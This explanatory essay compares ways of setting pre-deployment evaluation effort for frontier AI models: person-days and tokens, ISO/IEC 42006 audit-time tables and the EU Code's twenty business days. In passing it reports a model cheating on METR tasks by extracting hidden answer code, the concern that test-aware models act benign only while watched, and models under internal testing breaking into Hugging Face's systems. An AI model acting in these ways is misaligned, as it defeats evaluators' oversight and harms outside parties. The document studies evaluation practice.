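# How much evaluation effort a frontier AI release needs

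## What evaluation effort is and how it is counted

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Before a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases one to the public, people test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They also test it for harmful behaviour, such as deceiving its users, and for weaknesses in the safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring) that should prevent misuse. This work is usually called pre-deployment evaluation. It takes labour, calendar time and computing, which conflicts with the wish to release the model soon, and there is no settled rule for how much is enough.

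The developer's own teams do most of the testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says outside evaluators can also help by confirming the developer's claims, checking them with independent methods and adding expertise. Outside evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access to models and free tokens. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and they serve as a common unit for the computing that a test uses.

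Governments have their own institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers.

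### People, days and computing

A person-day is one day of work by one person. Elapsed time is the number of calendar days from the start of an evaluation to its end. Computing is the processing the model uses while it attempts the test tasks, which evaluators count in tokens or money. "Extensive testing" can mean a large amount of any of these, and a figure for one tells little about the others.

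A count of person-days doesn't distinguish work that must be done in sequence from work that can be done in parallel. Suppose an evaluator has forty person-days for testing a new model, and a full run of the test tasks takes one night. For the same wage bill, it can assign two testers for twenty days or twenty testers for two days. The two testers can start a run, read the failures in the morning, discover that the model kept failing because a tool was badly described, rewrite the description and run everything again. They could repeat this a dozen times, while the twenty testers have only one night between their two days and can make at most one correction. But twenty specialists can each probe a different field or try a different way around the safeguards, and two people could not match that range of knowledge in twenty days.

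Evaluation effort also includes computing. An evaluator who has 50 tasks, wants the model to attempt each one 10 times, and expects each attempt to use a million tokens needs 500 attempts and 500 million tokens. If the budget covers only a tenth of this, the evaluator can run each task once, drop 45 of the tasks, or cut off every attempt at 100,000 tokens. Running each task once leaves the result open to luck, dropping tasks leaves most of the subject untested, and cutting attempts short makes the model fail tasks it would have finished with more tokens. Adding testers or days would not fix any of these problems.

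The invented figures are not excessive, since AISI's *Optimal stopping* puts some frontier evaluations at hundreds of millions of tokens and warns that a fixed token budget can systematically underestimate what newer models can do. Money is a rougher measure of effort, and a large bill is weak evidence of a thorough test. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs by AI agents, or less than two dollars a run, while a single pass through one well-known benchmark with a frontier model can cost $2,829. In another experiment, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on the software around the model.

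A small token count is also weak evidence that an evaluation was careless. AISI built a tool that tracks the statistical uncertainty of each score during a run and ends the run once the estimate is precise enough or stops changing. On public benchmarks, AISI found that this cut the number of planned attempts by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores. The reduction would be smaller in an evaluation that planned few unnecessary attempts.

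Writers sometimes treat these quantities as one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that staffing stays constant, so that a longer period of access means more expert hours. That assumption fails when an evaluator meets a short deadline by adding people. The larger team may work the same number of expert hours but lose the chance to try, fail and try again.

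### The access window and the working time

Developers and evaluators most often publish elapsed time, usually as an access window, the period before release when the evaluator could use the model. Working time is the part of that window the evaluator spent testing the relevant version. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen lists published access periods and warns that access seven days before launch does not imply seven days of evaluation, and that the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) evaluators receive may differ meaningfully from the one the public gets.

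Testers can have access for much longer than they have to test the final model. Suppose the two testers with twenty days of access spend the first two connecting the model to their test software. At the start of day ten, the developer sends a newer checkpoint, so the earlier results describe a model that nobody will release. The developer needs the last three days to review the report. A summary could truthfully say "twenty days of access", but the testers had only eight days to test the newer checkpoint. If they also had weekends off, the twenty days covered four calendar weeks.

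The access window can also understate effort, because a lot of work can happen before it opens. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes designing, reviewing and approving experiments in advance, and even drafting reports of the results, so that the experiments can run as soon as a model arrives. A week of access may therefore follow months of preparation. Testers cannot finalise prompts and settings in advance, since those depend on how the model behaves. AISI was also considering doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" versions, but it said that how similar a proxy must be to the released model was an open question.

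### Where the time goes

To set up access, testers have to connect the model to their own software and check that it works properly, because a fault in how the developer or a cloud provider runs the model can lower its scores without the testers noticing. The International Network advises running a few test items and comparing the scores with those the developer has published.

Then the testers adapt their tests by deciding what to measure, which tasks measure it, how to word the instructions and how to score the answers. If another AI model grades the answers, they must compare its marks with human marks on a sample. An old test may also be useless because every recent model scores near the top.

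The next step is elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out what a model can do, up to its limit if that is what they want to measure. A short deadline often harms this step the most. Testers reword prompts, change how long the model may reason, give it software for browsing or writing files, train it further on examples from the field, or bypass its safeguards to see what it can do without them. They need separate tasks for tuning and for the final score so that they don't tune the model to the test itself. As a starting point, the Network's guide suggests two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result.

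Testers should first run a few tasks to check that the software records everything and that the scores are plausible, before they commit the full computing budget. After the full run they read the transcripts, especially those of failed attempts, because a zero can mean that the model lacked the ability, refused, or misread the answer format, or that the test was broken. If the test was at fault, they fix it and rerun the affected tasks. AI models now do some of this reading, which takes fewer person-days but more tokens, and the testers still have to compare a sample of the models' judgements with human ones.

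Evaluators need to read successful attempts as well. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 11 hours when the cheating attempts were counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. More runs would not have settled which figure was nearer the truth, and METR considered neither a robust measurement.

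The final steps are writing the report and having the developer review it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on that model before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and said that it changed no conclusions, but such a review still adds time. AISI's early estimates were that its lightest, automated tests took a few days to complete, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting.

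Time pressure cuts some of these steps more than others. Charnock and colleagues observe that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods, adapt existing ones, build software around the model or re-run failed tests, so they are left with basic prompting and ready-made benchmarks. Partly for this reason, the European Union's code of practice calls at least twenty business days appropriate for most such work.

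### What the result is supposed to show

A false negative is a test result that misses a capability or behaviour the model has. Poor elicitation, a tight token budget or too few attempts can produce one. Another cause is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research points out that a model that can deceive and can recognise tests could appear benign during testing and act differently after release. A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognised the test.

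Showing that a model cannot do a dangerous task takes more work than showing that it can. One success without cheating is enough to show that it can, but a failure shows only that the model failed with these prompts, these tools and this many tokens. Testers can then report that they "found no obvious problem", but before saying "the model cannot do this" they have to rule out other explanations for the failure. That means separate work to test a version of the model without refusals, provide better tools, allow longer attempts, bring in specialists in the field, and check that the model was trying. Even then, testing cannot prove that the model is incapable of the task. A more defensible claim is that a user with a stated level of skill, time and money would not get the model to do it. AISI conceded in its early paper that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match what a well-motivated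 actor could get out of a model.

The institute arranged its tests by the same logic. It first ran light automated tests to look for signs of trouble. If these suggested a relevant jump in capability, it followed with one to two weeks of manual elicitation and some attacks by experts. Large jumps or worrying findings led to several weeks of work by full teams of specialists, sometimes including studies of how much the model helps human volunteers. This design saves effort, but AISI itself acknowledged that if the light tests produce a false negative, nobody orders the heavy ones.

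Some claims are stronger than "no obvious problem" but weaker than "cannot". In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR mainly asked whether the model fit the trend of its predecessors. Establishing this takes less effort than establishing a limit on what the model could ever do, because earlier measurements provide part of the evidence. METR still made extra checks that it was not dramatically underestimating the model, and many of those relied on specific assurances from OpenAI.

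Rare behaviours also take more trials to detect. A behaviour that appears once in ten thousand conversations will probably not appear in a hundred, so testers have to base the number of trials on how rare an event they hope to catch. AISI's stopping tool requires more data when a model's estimated success rate falls below 1%, because a single rare success can be exactly what the test is meant to find.

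It seems sensible to decide what claim an evaluation should support before setting its budget. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports similar advice from the French national institute for evaluators who are short of time, computing or expertise. They should identify which decision the test will inform and which results would change it, start with light tests, and move to deeper ones if the light tests find something. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explicitly links claim to effort through four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification.

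### Depth of access

How much a tester learns in a day also depends on what the developer lets the tester see. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access opens some of the model's internals and allows further training, and white-box access opens all of the internals. Each increase in access can save labour. A tester who can read the model's written reasoning may see at once that it refused a task it could have done, which could take several more experiments to discover from the answer alone. A tester who can read the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words can estimate some of its tendencies without sampling hundreds of answers.

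Information from the developer can also reduce the effort an evaluation needs. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. However, the evaluator then depends on the developer's word for part of the result. Fuller access also brings security risks, and evaluators need time to learn unfamiliar internal systems.

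The deepest form so far is the embedded assessment, in which evaluators get access to a company's systems, staff and documents much as employees do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the early cases. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research also spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. The Anthropic exercise took about fifteen person-days, no more than a small external test might use. OpenAI has since promised evaluators "employee level" access, though NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found its pilot programme much more restrictive than that.

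Some risks can't be caught by any amount of shallow testing. In the incident at OpenAI, models being tested internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Twenty more days of testing the finished model would therefore not have helped.

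## ISO/IEC 42006: auditor days set by headcount

A published rule already sets the number of person-days for one kind of AI audit that companies can buy. The audit leads to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In July 2025 the two organizations added ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the certification bodies that carry out these audits. It has an annex on audit time and a longer one of worked calculations (ISO, 2025). The audit-time calculation starts from the number of people who do the client's AI work. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), a draft for adopting the standard in Europe, was open for public comment from August to October 2026.

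Certifiers must use ISO/IEC 42006's rule for setting auditor days by headcount. The rule wasn't written for testing frontier models, but it matters here because no rule about how long to test a model is mandatory.

### What the auditors certify

The certificate covers an "AI management system". This term refers to an organisation's policies, objectives and processes, rather than software, for governing the AI it develops, provides or uses. Auditors look at, for example, how the organisation assesses risks, records where its data came from, and handles complaints.

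They do this mainly by interviewing staff, watching them work and reading documents. Those are the methods in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for audits of management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* quotes that standard alongside the AI rules. NABCB is India's accreditation board, the kind of body that checks the certifiers. An auditor may well read the results of the company's tests on its model, but none of the three methods involves testing the model again.

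ISO requires every certificate to include a statement that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". A developer can therefore advertise that it has a certified management system, but cannot put the certificate on a chatbot as a mark of safety. A separate scheme for certifying products may use the certificate as part of its evidence.

A client can also tell the certifier before the audit that some material, including source code and raw data, is too sensitive to show. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit can't start until the two sides agree on access.

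The auditors are generalists compared with the people who evaluate models. ISO asks for four years of work experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, 24 hours of relevant training and some auditing experience. Technical experts can join them. A person-day of this work is hardly comparable to a person-day that a virologist spends questioning a model about pathogens.

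### From headcount to base days

ISO (2025) sells the full standard for 159 Swiss francs. Sensiba, an audit firm, publishes the following base figures on its website and attributes them to ISO/IEC 42006. The values in the last column are calculated by division, using the largest team in each band.

| People in AI work | AI producer (days) | AI developer or provider (days) | AI user (days) | Several roles (days) | Producer days per person |
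|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 0.50 |
| 11–15 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.28 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 6 | 11.5 | 0.19 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 0.15 |
| 66–85 | 11 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 0.13 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0.10 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 17.5 | 0.07 |

Sensiba says an AI producer is responsible for the full life cycle of products or services that use AI, from design to deployment. A company such as OpenAI makes models, sells access to them and uses them in its own work, so it seems to belong in the column for several roles. But Sensiba says an organisation can also estimate its audit time from whichever of its roles has the higher value. For 175 people, the column for several roles gives 17.5 days, about a third more than the 13 days for a single role. Both figures are calculated before considering what the company's models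 can do.

Besides the research team, the headcount includes the people who monitor and maintain AI systems, manage their risks or oversee their ethics, and the IT and security staff who support them. Contractors, outside vendors and part-time workers count too. The company converts part-time hours into full-time equivalents, and does the same for employees who spend only some of their time on AI.

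Audit days rise much more slowly than headcount. A team of 175 is 17.5 times the size of a team of 10, but the producer's audit takes only 2.6 times as many days, which is close to the cube root of 17.5. The extra 165 people add eight days, or about one day for every 21 people.

There is a reasonable case for auditor days growing more slowly than headcount. A company needs one AI policy and one risk assessment procedure whether 10 people work under them or 175, and auditors only have to read each document once. They also interview a sample of the staff, which doesn't have to grow in proportion to headcount. The case is weaker if the additional people do new kinds of work. A developer that grows from 60 people to 170 may have added teams for biological safeguards, agents that run inside the company, and sales to hospitals. The table adds three days for all the extra audit work, including learning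 about these three new subjects.

### Adjustments and their limits

Headcount determines only the starting figure for audit time. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, as NABCB quotes it, the certifier must also consider the complexity of the client, its technology and regulation, any outsourcing, the results of earlier audits, the number and location of its sites, and the risks of its products and activities. A marked-up draft of the AI standard from ISO (2025) has headings for remote work, deviations from the baseline, later extensions of the certificate's scope, and factors that adjust the audit time.

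The best public account of how such adjustments work comes from an older rule for other kinds of certificate, IAF's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023). Certifiers know it as MD 5. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) brought together accreditation bodies from around the world so that a certificate from one country would count in another. (Bright Defense's *ISO 27001:2022 Deadline Puts Legacy Certificates At Risk* reports that a successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation, launched in January 2026.)

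Under MD 5, the certifier gives each relevant factor a weight and adds it to or subtracts it from the base. Highly complex processes, heavy regulation, several buildings or a workforce that needs interpreters add time. A mature management system, a client the certifier already knows or a very small site reduces it. Factors can cancel each other out, and the certifier has to record its reasons. The total reduction may not exceed 30% of the figure in the table, but MD 5 sets no similar limit on increases.

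European Accreditation's *Question 48.4 Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 20000-6* (2024) describes a calculator that a certification body built to set audit time for IT service management, where the same 30% limit on reductions applies. In the example, the client got reductions of 20% for an earlier certificate, 20% for a combined audit, 20% for identical work on all shifts and 10% for relying little on third parties, while complex processes added back 10%. The calculator capped the resulting 60% reduction at the permitted 30%. It gave the maximum reduction in 95% of cases. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, ruled that a method that regularly exceeds the limit by so much isn't credible.

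ISO/IEC 42006 adds its own restrictions. NABCB quotes a clause that lets the certifier divide the calculated time among its team but not reduce the total. That time must cover report writing and team discussion. The certifier must schedule separate time for any checks that a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) has been corrected. It also may not use a trial audit to justify a shorter real one.

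### The audit cycle, with an example

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the management system's documents and design, judge whether the company is ready for stage 2, and write a report, which the certifier reviews before stage 2 begins. In stage 2, they check that the system works in practice and that the company follows its own policies and procedures. If the company has a major nonconformity and the certifier can't verify the correction within six months of stage 2, the certifier must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification.

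The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit in each of the first two years, with the first visit no more than 12 months after the certification decision, and carries out a recertification audit in the third. Surveillance audits are narrower than the initial audit and cover changes to the system, complaints, and whether the company has dealt with earlier findings. Under MD 5, surveillance each year takes about a third as long as the initial audit, and recertification takes about two-thirds as long as a new initial audit would.

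An AI producer might have 44 full-time staff working on its models, 16 employees who spend half their time on AI, six full-time contractors, and two people in IT and security who support the system. The 16 half-time employees count as eight, so the headcount is 60, and the table gives 10 days.

This example takes two weights from the IT service case and the other ratios from MD 5, so the result illustrates the method and is not an official AI quotation. The company's complex processes add 10%, and the certificate it already holds takes off 20%. The net 10% reduction brings the initial audit to nine days. If the certifier had found grounds for the largest reduction MD 5 allows, the audit would have taken seven days.

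Suppose the certifier gives three of the nine days to stage 1 and six to stage 2. (IAF notes that stage 2 is normally longer.) At least 80% of the nine days, or a little over seven, should go to the audit itself, between the opening and closing meetings. The rest is for planning and writing. Two auditors could finish in four and a half working days. Surveillance then takes three days in the first year and three in the second, and recertification takes six, if the company hasn't changed. The total is 21 auditor days in about three years.

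### Older tables for other risks

The headcount method long predates today's AI industry. IAF (2013) based an earlier edition of MD 5 on guidance from 2005 and 2006, and warned that personnel numbers were a starting point and "not the sole consideration".

For a quality management system, IAF gives two days for 6–10 people, eight for 126–175, and 22 for 8,501–10,700. The AI figures for a producer are higher at the sizes both tables cover, at 5 and 13 days. The environmental table has a separate column for each level of complexity. A business with 126–175 people gets 12 days if its environmental complexity is high, as in oil refining, and 4.5 if it is limited, as in telecommunications. The nature of the business therefore changes the base number of days by a factor of nearly three, before the certifier makes any adjustment.

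The columns of the AI table are for roles, so two producers with the same number of employees start from the same number of auditor days, even if one makes software that sorts holiday photographs and the other makes a model that can find flaws in banking systems. Any difference has to come from the adjustments, which depend on the judgement of a certifier whom the client pays.

ISO/IEC 27006-1 sets out the corresponding rules for information security certificates. ISO (2024) made audit time a binding annex and cites MD 5 in the bibliography. The previous edition, as quoted in European Accreditation's *Question 35.3 ISO 27001 ISMS calculation of audit time* (2018), starts the calculation from everyone who works under the organisation's control, on all shifts. European Accreditation's *Question 36.8 Audit time for ISO/IEC 27006* (2018) adds that certifiers should read the headcount bands as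 a continuous line, so that one new employee doesn't suddenly add a day. If the AI table worked the same way, the company with 60 people would start from about 9.6 days instead of the band's 10.

Security auditors can also reduce the headcount when many people do the same job. European Accreditation's *Question 48.6 Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024) gives the example of a company with 49 technicians, 49 support staff and 49 service desk staff. The certifier may count each group as the square root of its size, which is seven, for a total of 21 people. The certifier must show that the work within each group is identical and consider how risky that work is.

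The AI producer column probably repeats the information-security values. The same question and answer puts the difference between an audit for 12 people and one for 21 at one day. The AI producer column has the same difference, with six days for 12 people and seven for 21. The difference is half a day in the column for developers and providers, and a day and a half in the column for several roles. One match can't establish that all eight figures are the same. If they are, the base time for auditing an AI producer came from information-security audit times, not from experience of AI audits.

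### Whether more days make a better audit

IAF supports its method by saying experience has shown that the time an effective audit needs depends on more than the number of personnel. It presents the tables as a framework for planning, and doesn't report how many problems auditors find in eight days that they would miss in five. European Accreditation likewise judged, without giving a measurement, that reductions far beyond 30% would make an audit less effective. These opinions deserve some weight because they come from people who have supervised many audits, but they don't show that an audit covering 60 people needs 10 days rather than seven.

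The records needed for a better answer ought to exist, because certifiers have to record the length of each audit and the reasons for it, and keep their files for the current three-year cycle plus one more. A researcher with access could compare companies of the same size whose audits differed in length. The comparison would need care because certifiers give shorter audits to companies with mature systems, so shorter audits would find fewer problems even if they missed none. It would be more convincing to add two days to some audits at random and count the problems auditors found in the extra time.

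IAF recognises that equal numbers of days can differ in value. It warns that two auditors working half a day each may achieve less than one auditor working a whole day, and says that an auditor with a technical expert achieves more than an auditor alone. The warning also applies to the twenty testers who had only two days.

### A new model from the same staff

Suppose the company with 60 people releases a model that writes short programs and a year later, with the same headcount, releases one that can break into well-defended networks. The base is ten days in both years, because the table includes neither the model's capability nor the computing that went into it.

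The certifier can treat the new model as a source of complexity or risk and add audit time. The company must promptly tell the certifier about major changes to its management system, and the certifier must adapt its surveillance to the risks of the company's AI systems. The certifier can also visit at short notice after a complaint or a change. But a new model does not necessarily change the management system. If the company put the new model through the same approval process as the last one, it could argue that the management system is working as certified.

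More auditor days alone wouldn't close this gap. An auditor with an extra week could read more records of the company's tests and interview more of the people who ran them. That could expose a skipped step or a risk assessment that ignored hacking, both worth finding. But it wouldn't show whether the model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because the testers gave it too few tokens.

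The audit schedule also suits model releases poorly. If the company releases a model every three months, its 21 auditor days cover about twelve releases, at less than two days each, and most of those releases would fall between visits. This schedule is reasonable for checking a process that changes slowly, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release a model before the next audit.

Headcount can fall when an audit needs more time. If AI agents take over enough of the programming and testing that 25 people can do the work of the 60, the base falls from ten days to seven, although the auditors now have to understand a process in which machines make many of the decisions. MD 5 also allows a reduction for a high level of automation, except in health and safety audits. That makes sense for a bottling plant, where a machine does the same thing all day, but much less sense where the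 automated part of the operation is the main source of risk.

The client also helps decide what the audit covers. Schellman, another certification firm, says organisations generally build the scope of their ISO certificates around the systems that customers use, because customers usually request the certificate. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If the certifier applies that clause loosely, the scope could leave out internal testing, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

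Sensiba's table stops at 175 people, and a frontier developer may have thousands. If the producer figures rose by one day per band beyond that, as the quality figures do, a company with 3,000 people in scope would start from 22 days. That is about a week more than METR's employee spent on one part of Anthropic's monitoring, and the auditors can cover the whole management system in that time only because they examine nearly everything in less depth.

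### Why certifiers fix the days in advance

The main argument for setting auditor days by headcount is that a common rule keeps careful certifiers from losing business to quick ones. Companies choose and pay their certifier, and the price depends heavily on the number of auditor days, so a certifier that offers six days will usually underbid one that offers ten. The client can't easily tell what the other four days would have found, and may prefer not to know. This argument depends little on how well headcount measures risk.

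IAF's stated aim is consistency, both between certifiers and between similar clients of the same certifier. Headcount suits that aim because an outsider can check it against a payroll, and certifiers who disagree about how dangerous a company's AI is can still agree that 60 people work on it. A measure of risk would be closer to what the audit is about, but would leave the certifier and client more to bargain over.

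The calculator that produced the maximum reduction in 95% of cases suggests that the pressure to cut audit time is real. Much of MD 5 closes off ways to save time. Certifiers may not plan longer working days to reduce the number of days. Travel and breaks don't count towards the time on site, and neither trainees nor observers count as auditors. An accreditation body can ask a certifier to show that its average audit is not significantly shorter than the tables imply, so a habit of small reductions should show up even when each one has a plausible excuse.

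The rules have drawbacks. ANAB, an American accreditation body, advertises a course on MD 5 by saying that certification bodies often find IAF's documents "overly prescriptive" and think they make audit time too complicated to work out. The course is meant to persuade them that they can treat each client case by case. Certification bodies also have more than one set of rules to learn. IAF's *Guidance on the Determination of Audit Time for Integrated Audit* (2022) notes that methods for calculating audit time have multiplied along with management standards.

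This defence holds for the limits on reductions, the recorded reasons and the checks by an outside body, but it is much weaker for headcount, because certifiers can keep those protections without the table. IAF has them do this in environmental audits of "special" cases, which include nuclear power stations and stores of large quantities of hazardous material. The table gives no figure for these cases, and the certifier has to work out and justify the time for each client. A frontier developer has more in common with those clients than with a photo-sorting company with the same number of staff.

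## The EU Code of Practice: twenty business days

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, gives a figure of twenty business days for testing the model itself. The Act places extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they match the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about five to fifteen companies would have these duties, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

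### What Appendix 3.4 asks for

Appendix 3.4 lists what a developer must give the teams that evaluate its model, including enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

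Twenty business days is four working weeks. The list of tasks ends with analysis, so writing the report and having the developer review it would presumably take extra time. The wording covers time to do the work rather than time with access to the model. Since designing tests counts as part of the work, a developer could argue that an evaluator who prepared for fifteen days and then had the model for only five received the full twenty. The appendix doesn't settle whether this would be acceptable.

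The phrase "most systemic risks" is also vague. Every company that signs the Code must assess four risks: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Charnock and colleagues presume that "most" covers all four. The appendix lists no exceptions and doesn't specify whether one would need more time or less. An automatically marked quiz might take a few days, while a study of how much a model helps human volunteers, one of the methods the Code lists, could easily take more than four weeks.

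It is also unclear whether each risk gets its own twenty business days. Four teams could test for the four risks at the same time and finish in four weeks. A single team that spent twenty days on each risk in turn would need 80 business days, or sixteen weeks. The amount of labour is also unclear, since twenty business days is 20 person-days for one tester and 200 for ten. The Code asks for "adequate staffing" and lets a developer accept an outside evaluator's assurance that the evaluator has it.

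The Code is more specific about testers' qualifications. A team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests that testers show this with a doctorate or equivalent research experience, a recognised evaluation method they developed, or three years of relevant work. By comparison, ISO's auditors need only one year of AI-related work.

The computing budget has to cover long runs, parallel runs and repeats, but the Code doesn't specify a number of tokens. Developers must also provide engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that can make a model look less capable than it is. Testers should get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its written reasoning and internal workings. They should also get information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), relevant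 training data and earlier test results.

Appendix 3.2 may require more than the twenty business days. It requires testers to be at least as good at eliciting a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. Twenty business days of specialist work is probably more than a lone amateur would manage. But the Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If a group like that wanted to misuse a model, a small team of testers could use its full twenty days and still fail to meet Appendix 3.2.

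All this applies to the developer's own evaluation teams. Appendix 3.5 extends it to the independent outside evaluators that the developer must normally also bring in.

### When a developer may do less

Appendix 3 applies to the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before putting a model on the market. Signatories also run lighter tests during development, at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. These tests don't have to meet the appendix's requirements. For the full assessment, signatories don't have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate.

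The largest exemption lets a developer skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have passed the full assessment, with a report to the Commission's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

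The developer then compares the new model with the reference model. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen. It must also score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or a minor gain that doesn't materially raise the risk. Finally, the new model must have no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

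Suppose a developer releases a large model in March after a full assessment, and a smaller one in June. The small model scores lower on biology and manipulation, the same on tests for loss of control, and clearly higher on hacking. The exemption applies to each risk separately, so the developer needs outside evaluators only for hacking. The developer still has to assess all four risks itself, but it can reuse any parts of the March assessment that are still valid.

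This is a sensible way to save effort, but it relies heavily on the benchmarks. If the March model scored 97% on a test, a far more capable model could score at most three points higher, and the two might look alike. The European Commission guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a safety margin for measurement error, both of which the developer chooses. The treatment of older models is weaker, because a chain of comparisons can start from a model that never went through the Code's assessment. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

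A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it looked for qualified ones early and failed to appoint any. One acceptable search is a public call open for 20 business days, a separate use of the same number. A developer that goes without outside evaluators must count the missing evidence as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer acting in good faith may also deliver its full report to the AI Office up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report that justifies the release. It must still do the testing before the release.

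### Legal standing and enforcement

Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that the Code also informs how the Commission judges companies that choose to show compliance another way. The twenty business days can therefore matter to companies that haven't signed.

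Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the twenty-day provision, and Meta did not sign the code. Meta's Joel Kaplan complained of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

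The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that a recent package of amendments delayed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this enforcement date. The Office can now demand information and access to a model, order measures to reduce risk, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them, and to use its powers when these aren't enough.

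The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit of that size can't repeat every developer's tests and will depend largely on what developers tell it.

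Giving evaluators only ten days would probably not break the Act on its own, because the twenty days are an example in a voluntary document. The Office would have to argue that the evaluation as a whole was inadequate, and the developer could reply that its tests were automated and ready in advance. That reply would be reasonable for a set of quiz questions but not for a new kind of hacking test.

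The Office should at least be able to find out what access and resources evaluators inside and outside the company had, because signatories must describe these in their reports. Signatories must also keep a record of key decisions in case the Office asks for it. The public gets a summary at most. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers still decide when to stop testing and don't have to disclose this as a decision. The record of key decisions weakens this objection somewhat, but the Code doesn't specifically require a developer to explain why it stopped on, say, day ten, which a regulator would want to know.

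### Where the number comes from

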